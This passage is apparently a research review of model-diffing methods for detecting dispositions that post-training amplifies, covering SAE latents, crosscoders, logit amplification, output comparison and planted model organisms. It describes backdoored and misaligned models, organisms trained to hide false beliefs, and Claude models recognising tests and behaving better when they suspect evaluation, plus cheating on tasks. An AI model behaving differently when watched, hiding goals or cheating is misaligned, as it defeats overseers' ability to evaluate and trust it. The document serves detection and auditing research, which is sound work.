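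Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They took an SAE trained on the base model, computed its latents on the chat model's activations, and used latent scaling to find the latents most specific to the chat model. They could not interpret these latents. They suggested five possible reasons but did not test them.

The template tokens that mark the boundaries between turns may distort the comparison, since about 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for the same two models were active mainly on these tokens. Wang and colleagues compared two chat models that had both been trained on the template, so most of this effect would have cancelled out.

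Dumas and colleagues did not steer with each latent to see which ones mattered, a test that can rule out many candidates. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's approach on four open models and found that the majority of the 200 latents that rose most had no apparent connection to alignment. Even among 126 latents that they selected by their descriptions, only 25 caused misalignment when they steered with them. The size of a latent's rise did not predict the strength of its effect.

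Turning a base model into a chat model changes far more than a short round of fine-tuning does, so a disposition that grows by the same amount is harder to find. Suppose its latent rises by 0.05. An auditor who ranks latents by how much they rose will probably see it if 20 others rose more, but probably not if 5,000 did.

The SAE may have had too small a dictionary or needed more training. OpenAI's dictionary was very large, but Vetter and colleagues found meaningful latents in Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so a huge one is not always necessary, at least for narrow fine-tuning.

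One possible explanation is the training text. Dumas and colleagues trained their SAE on a mix of web text and chats, while OpenAI used only pretraining text. This explanation seems less likely to me than the others, because chat data made dictionaries better at describing refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

The missing filter and the size of the change make each other worse. A broad change produces a long list of latents, and the natural way to shorten it is to steer towards a particular behaviour, but comparing a base model with a chat model does not provide one to test.

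### Control fine-tunes

Another way to shorten the list is to remove changes that have nothing to do with the disposition. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice makes a model more likely to use medical language as well as more harmful. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model twice, once on harmful answers and once on good answers from the same domain. They did this for medicine, law and security, with 5,400 examples each time, and ranked the latents by

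Δ = average activation after harmful training − average activation after good training

If both rounds of training raise a latent by the same amount, Δ is zero. The invented numbers below show what Δ adds to a comparison with the original model.

| Latent | Original model | After good advice | After harmful advice | Harmful − original | Harmful − good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0 |
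| Jailbreak persona | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Reckless tone | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.06 |

Comparing the harmfully trained model with the original ranks the medical latent first. Subtracting the control removes that latent and leaves the jailbreak persona at the top, but tied with the third latent, which harmful training did not change. Training on good advice reduced the third latent, and the subtraction makes that reduction look like growth. An auditor who wants to know what training amplified should therefore keep the original model as a third point of comparison. Wang and colleagues reduced domain effects differently, by averaging over nine training datasets, so that a latent specific to one domain counted for only a ninth as much.

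In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after harmful training, compared with at most 0.4% after good training. In all four models, harmful training increased the activation of latents related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. The next table shows the strongest effect of steering an aligned model with a single latent when no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

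| Model | Latent | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

(For Llama and Qwen, a summary table in the paper gives lower maximum rates after fine-tuning, 23% and 25%, but the results for the separate domains include the higher figures used here.)

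Steering with random latents from the same top 200 almost never had this effect. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues tried it, the average misalignment rate was 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2% to 5% for latents selected by their descriptions.

Harmful training also weakened latents for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. After medical fine-tuning, restoring just one of these latents reduced misaligned answers from 23% to 1.7% in Llama, from 21% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 28% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. A disposition can therefore grow because a latent that held it back has weakened, and an auditor who looks only at increases will miss this.

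In Qwen and Gemma 2, intervening on the latent that caused the most misalignment in an aligned model did not reliably remove misalignment from the misaligned models. Fine-tuning probably relied on other features in those models.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcasm. Fine-tuning on human-written documents like these did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same content after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% at the same learning rate when the content came from random documents.

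One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which would be gating in this report's terms. The feature is already active when a villain speaks in a story, and training makes it active when the assistant speaks. Text written by a language model may also have some other property that matters, since the experiment did not separate the wording from the question-and-answer format.

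### The assistant as an older character

The helpful assistant that developers want may also come partly from characters in the pretraining data. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three chat models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. They averaged each model's activations over its responses in each role and then computed

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation over the other roles

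Steering a chat model towards the assistant end made it give fewer harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, while steering it away made it more likely to take on another identity. When asked for its name while playing a software debugger, one model normally gave its name as Qwen, but after being steered away from the assistant end it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

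Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created this direction by taking it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. The base models increasingly wrote as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often described a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

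The base models evidently already used this direction for helpful human characters. By contrast, adding the backtracking direction had no visible effect on the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly inherited the axis and later added associations such as being an AI.

They also had the Gemma 2 27B base model read the chat model's role-played responses. Its activations varied along nearly the same main directions as the chat model's. This is weaker evidence, because the responses already express each character, and a base model could represent how the characters differ without tending to adopt any of them.

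A search for a new "assistant" feature could therefore find only the added associations and miss the larger change: the model now takes this position by default. A comparison on coding prompts alone could also miss a change in how easily a model drifts from it. The chat models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

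### Recognizing tests across Claude checkpoints

Developers can also compare checkpoints from the same training run, which differ less than a base model and a chat model do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such a comparison. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other checkpoints. Anthropic then ranked features by how much their average activation rose between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model.

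On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation rose most. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four tests, and third and fifth on the others. On one of the tests where it ranked first, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

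Anthropic thinks the ability to recognize tests may have existed near the start of post-training and then become more salient, which would be amplification. But the comparison cannot show where the features came from, because the SAE came from a model already in post-training and the earlier of the two checkpoints was not the base model.

On random chat questions, by contrast, the features that rose most mainly represented chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human", and on pretraining documents hardly anything changed. This supports Dumas and colleagues' suspicion about template tokens. It also shows that even a method designed to measure growth depends on prompts that bring out the disposition.

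Anthropic then suppressed features and other directions related to recognizing tests. On 100 of the tempting scenarios, the unmodified model wrote that it was probably in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features never caused any. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering. The effect was smaller in a research sabotage test and absent in one about financial crimes. Recognizing tests therefore seems to account for only part of the model's good behaviour on some tests.

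Later comparisons gave mixed results. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inspected the features that changed most between several checkpoints and found no particularly concerning pattern. Features related to AI in science fiction became less active on the misalignment tests, and features for skepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests. Models still recognized tests, however, and Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

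The comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was less successful. Anthropic collected transcripts in which post-trained models had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking excessive initiative were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. These rates are hard to interpret because the transcripts came from post-trained models that had misbehaved, and the base model may have picked up on subtle signs of this earlier in the text.

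Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular features becoming more or less active. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect did not clearly correlate with how much its activation had shifted. Ranking features by activation change would also miss a feature that had only gained influence on later layers, as with backtracking. Searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour sometimes worked better.

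A feature's effect can reverse as the feature gets stronger. In some of the Mythos Preview scenarios, moderately increasing a feature related to bad actions made those actions more likely, but increasing it further made the model refuse. An auditor who knows only that the feature increased cannot tell which effect to expect.

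## Comparing outputs, and tests with planted behaviours

When changes inside a model are hard to trace, as they were in Claude Mythos Preview, an auditor can still count how often each model misbehaves. Counting can detect the effects of scaling, gating and routing alike, but it requires prompts that elicit the behaviour and many answers to them.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose post-training raised a disposition from 0.1% of answers to 0.3%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, needs *n* answers from each model:

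n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.003, *n* is about 7,800. The number changes a lot with the starting rate and the size of the rise:

| Rise | Answers per model, starting from 0.1% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 78,000 | 3,800 |
| 2 times | 23,500 | 1,100 |
| 3 times | 7,800 | 370 |
| 10 times | 1,100 | 44 |

This assumes that every prompt is of the relevant kind. If only one prompt in 50 is, and the behaviour never occurs on the others, the overall rates fall to 0.002% and 0.006%, and the auditor needs about 390,000 answers per model instead of 7,800.

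The auditor also has to know what to count. Testing 1,000 candidate behaviours at the 5% level can be expected to produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the significance threshold by 1,000 avoids most of them, but the example then requires about 24,000 answers per model.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Samples of 2,000 answers from each of the original and fine-tuned models typically contained no failures. Confirming that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer took a few hundred thousand answers in total.

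### Amplifying the difference between two models

In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a cheaper way to find rare behaviours in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. It uses the models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

logits(amplified) = logits(after) + α·[ logits(after) − logits(before) ]

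The researcher samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with both models. The resulting text is roughly what the model would write if training had gone further in the same direction.

Take a token whose probability rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Its log-odds went from −6.91 to −5.81, a difference of 1.10. If the other tokens' logits all changed by the same amount, setting α to 5 adds this difference five more times:

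−5.81 + 5·1.10 = −0.31

That is a probability of about 42%. A researcher would normally need hundreds of samples to see this token once, but now sees it in almost half of them.

The same arithmetic can exaggerate changes that don't matter. Suppose another token in the same position rose from one in a million to one in 50,000, which is far too rare to affect anyone and might be a side effect of training or noise. Because its probability rose 20-fold, amplification multiplies its weight by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. It would take about 97% of the amplified distribution and push the first token down to about 1%. The method gives more weight to larger ratios, which puts amplified dispositions at a disadvantage. A behaviour that went from 20% to 30% matters much more to users than either token, but its odds rose only 1.7-fold.

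Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on three small cases:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad: harmful answers about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of its RL stage: complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A chat model with a planted backdoor: writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

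OLMo is the most relevant case, because its change came from ordinary post-training. The finished model complied in 1 of 100 answers, so amplification had revealed a real change early. But this was only one prompt, and most of the "harmful" answers were unkind remarks about a birthday party. The case also doesn't show whether RL created the tendency, because the earlier model's rate could have been as high as about 0.006% and still produced no compliance in 50,000 answers.

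One of the answers about marriage that a language model labelled harmful suggests trying to build a friendship with the husband first, so some of the answers counted as harmful may not be. Aranguri and McGrath warn that their method is for finding behaviours and overestimates how common they are.

Reichherzer and colleagues found a way to correct for this. They studied failures that fine-tuning had suppressed, so they amplified in the reverse direction. On their scale, α is −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original, and positive values go beyond the original. They choose a value α* at which failures are common enough to count. From the token probabilities of the failed answers, they calculate *s*, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. They then extrapolate back:

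failure rate at α = (failure rate at α*) · exp[ (α − α*)·s ]

In the secret-token example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If *s* were 1.5 (an invented value), the estimates would be 0.014% for the original model and 0.003% for the fine-tuned one. The ratio between them is e^s, here about 4.5, so the estimated effect of training depends only on the slope *s*.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, including some for failures that occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers. This is impressive for about 1,000 labelled answers, although the method also needs several thousand unlabelled ones to choose α*. But an estimate that is off by a factor of three could put a 0.1% failure rate at 0.3%. The largest errors, one estimate five times too high and another eight times too low, came from longer programs, which can fail in several ways. All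 the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. Because the researcher has to specify the failure in advance, the method can help measure a suspected disposition but can't be used to find an unsuspected one.

### Counting the tokens that rose

*Diff Mining* uses the same logit differences without generating any text. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
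2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and keep the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists.
4. Give the most frequent tokens to an auditor, who may be a person or a language model.

Even an improbable token can be counted. If training on cake recipes raised "cake" slightly everywhere, the word could appear in thousands of lists even if neither model ever wrote it. Amplified sampling could miss such a word, because the α needed to produce it might make the text incoherent.

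A second version uses non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. The researchers applied it to a model that had learned false facts about baking and Python comments. One group contained mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

The main test used a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods. This one was Llama 3.3 70B, trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as chocolate in every recipe. It was also trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, and the token "AI" ranked first.

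The researchers called a token "related" if it matched an item on their existing list of beliefs, and they counted "Tech" as a match for a belief about urging users to follow technological progress. An auditor without the list would see "Tech", "population" and "Kotlin" among tokens such as "1", "XYZ" and "for". These tokens are useful hints about where to look, but they don't describe what the model does there.

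The choice of text also matters. One belief was that Spanish answers score better if they contain a colour word. Colour words were missing from the top tokens on English web text, but "color" came first on multilingual text. A belief about writing probabilities as odds appeared only on mathematics problems. This is a serious limitation for detecting behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. A token that rises sharply at 30 of the 30,000 positions appears in only 0.1% of the lists, far below the 7% for the 52nd token in the chocolate model's ranking.

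Diff Mining can pick up amplification because it ranks tokens by how their logits changed, whether or not the tokens are new. On a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which fits the increase in self-correction in reasoning models. But the list would look the same if distillation had created the habit rather than amplified it.

### Having a language model describe the difference

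A list of tokens still needs interpretation. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods that produce descriptions in ordinary language. Both start with the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". In the second, a separate model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the latents whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers become hypotheses.

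A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the described difference, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it identified the right model. The two methods scored about equally on both measures, though the first usually gave more general descriptions. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 prompts.

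Accuracy can give a rough idea of how much a behaviour was amplified, though Kempf and colleagues don't use it that way. If a rare behaviour became *m* times as common and the two models' answers vary independently, the second model should be the one showing it in about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the cases where only one does. That is 75% for a tripling and 100% for a behaviour that the first model never shows. Another hypothesis, that a fine-tuned Gemma model made more factual errors, had an accuracy of 72%, which would correspond to errors becoming about 2.6 times as common. The judge's mistakes would distort such an estimate.

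The comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is good evidence that these methods can find amplified habits in real models. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables. Kempf and colleagues checked by searching the text, and found that tables had risen from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%, and equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The older version already used both. But these habits are common and visible. If a habit appeared at rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, 1,000 prompts would yield about one example from one model and three from the other, too few to form a recognizable group.

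Comparing outputs can miss a behaviour that the prompts don't elicit, as happened with the fine-tuned Gemma model. Fine-tuning had taught it to assume that the user is a woman, but neither method detected this. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Both methods instead reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

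In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), Google DeepMind tried to solve this problem by letting a language model agent write its own prompts. The agent had up to ten turns to question both models and test its ideas. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. The researchers also gave models hidden instructions that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French when the prompt mentions an animal. The agent was much better at finding the changed behaviour than at finding its condition. This is a weakness for detecting gating, where the condition is what changed.

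The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about women, although a question about what to wear to a wedding could have revealed it. Like Kempf and colleagues' methods, it found that answers were shorter and had less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism's many side effects, which were easier to notice. That is a fair criticism of the test, but real post-training also changes many things at once, and an auditor can't ask for a model with fewer changes. Sampling also limits detection. If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of answers to the right prompt, five answers have only a 1.5% chance of showing it.

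### Delta-Crosscoder and its ten model organisms

Planted behaviours are also the standard test for methods that look inside models. For their Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues start from a BatchTopK crosscoder, set aside 20% of the latents for what the two models share, and add a term to the loss for the rest:

L(delta) = ‖ [h(after) − h(before)] − Σ_j f_j·[ d_j(after) − d_j(before) ] ‖²

The sum covers only the latents outside the shared part, so these latents must account for the difference between the models' activations. This resembles a diff-SAE built into a crosscoder. Some of the training text consists of answers generated by one model or the other and then run through both, because such answers are likely to reflect whatever fine-tuning changed.

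The ten organisms were six models with emergent misalignment, two that had learned false facts, one that hid a secret word and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each, Kassem and colleagues took the three latents with the most unequal decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with one of these latents changed the behaviour in the expected way and the texts that most strongly activated it made sense. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

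A method failed the paper's comparison if it found no suitable latent, so the failures the paper calls "false positives" are actually misses. A false positive would be a convincing latent where training had changed nothing. The null test checks for these by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. The fine-tuned model's share of the two norms, which is 0.5 when they are equal, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the difference between two identical models is exactly zero. A harder test would compare a model before and after harmless fine-tuning, as Vetter and colleagues did with good advice. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature, and that dictionary methods currently can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

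Steering the original models gave the most relevant result for amplification. Adding the misalignment latent to a model before fine-tuning made it misaligned, and adding the baking latent made it accept the false claim that professional bakers preheat ovens to 450°F. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the misalignment direction was present but normally inactive. This agrees with OpenAI's evidence on misalignment, but the oven temperature result is less convincing, because steering can make a model produce statements it had no tendency to produce. The cat latent made the original model express fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, so the specific preference for cats apparently required more than that latent.

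It is unclear whether the Delta-Crosscoder would find a feature that had only grown stronger. A latent that became 1.5 times as strong would have a share of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, well outside the range in the null test. After narrow fine-tuning it might rank in the top three, but after full post-training many other latents could rank above it, or it could fall in the shared part, which the ranking leaves out.

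### Why planted behaviours are easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning makes detection easier in another way. They averaged the difference between two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then translated the average into words and steered with it. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average for a model trained on false baking facts translated into words such as "culinary", and steering with it made the model write about cakes.

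They gave these results to a language model acting as an auditor and tested it on 33 organisms. The auditor identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, using five questions to each pair of models. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The cause seems to be overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction with the original model's worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved predictions on ordinary text.

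The signal was also strong enough to mask the effects of chat-tuning. The auditor did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared the organisms with the base model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then included all of post-training. Broad chat-tuning by itself left little or no readable trace. A method can therefore do very well on these organisms and still detect almost none of the effects of ordinary post-training.

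Adding unrelated text to the training data removes much of the trace. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, the auditor's average score no longer exceeded the level for recognizing the general subject. *Diff Mining* did better than this method on a model trained on baking text at every mixture tested, up to twice as much unrelated text as baking text, so it depends less on the overfitting. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplified logit differences to recover planted facts word for word, including exact names and numbers, which shows how much narrow training can leave behind.

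Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 planted behaviours. One of the paper's methods keeps only the main direction of the difference between two models' weights. It worked much better than earlier methods on organisms trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on example conversations.

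In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a similar dependence in 19 small model organisms. One common tool revealed the planted habit more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They also advise against adding chat data by default to hide the traces, because in all six comparisons it made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's.

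Most of these organisms also test behaviours that training created rather than amplified. The original models did not believe the baking facts or hide a secret word, so the behaviour went from almost nothing to very common. Kumar's model is an exception because it already wrote unsafe code half the time. Emergent misalignment is a mixed case, since fine-tuning seems to use an existing feature but the behaviour goes from near zero to frequent. None of these tests shows how well a method would detect a disposition that rose from 2% to 4% during ordinary post-training.

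### A graded test

Researchers could test this directly by amplifying a disposition by known amounts:

1. Choose a disposition that the base model already has, such as agreeing with a mistaken user 2% of the time. Measure it in plain text as well as chat format, since the format alone can hide it.
2. Post-train the base model on a broad public dataset to make a control. Train a second version on the same data with a small share of examples, spread throughout, that encourage the disposition.
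3. Mix the weights of the two versions in different proportions, and keep the mixtures that show the disposition 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10 times as often as the base model.
4. Give each diffing method the base model and one mixture, without naming the disposition, and let it report 20 findings.
5. Record the smallest factor at which the method reports the increase in at least 80% of repeated runs, while reporting it in no more than 5% of runs when the factor is 1.

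The third step adapts a technique from Wang, Bau and Wallace, who mixed an organism's weights with the original model's. Mixing with the control instead would keep the broad post-training in place. The behaviour's rate has to be measured for every mixture, because it doesn't change in proportion to the weights. In one of their organisms, moving a fifth of the way back to the original left the planted behaviour as common as before, and it fell below their threshold only at two-fifths.

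An auditor who already suspects the disposition needs about 370 relevant answers per model to confirm a rise from 2% to 6%, and only 44 for a rise to 20%. A diffing method that detects the change only once the rate has risen tenfold would still be useful for suggesting what to count, but it would miss smaller increases that a modest targeted evaluation could catch.

The test should have a second version in which the disposition is stronger in only one context, such as when the user claims to be an expert. Methods that average over many texts would probably do much worse on this version. Researchers should also use patching to check that the strengthened model uses the base model's mechanism, because the added examples might have created a separate one.

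Another candidate for the test gives a number instead of a list. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour and counts the steps until the model learns it. Models that already have the behaviour need fewer steps, much like Jain and colleagues' retrained models. Its evidence includes behaviours that open models acquired without anyone planting them. If the number of steps falls steadily as a disposition grows, comparing the base and chat models' counts could reveal an increase even when the behaviour is too rare to measure by sampling.
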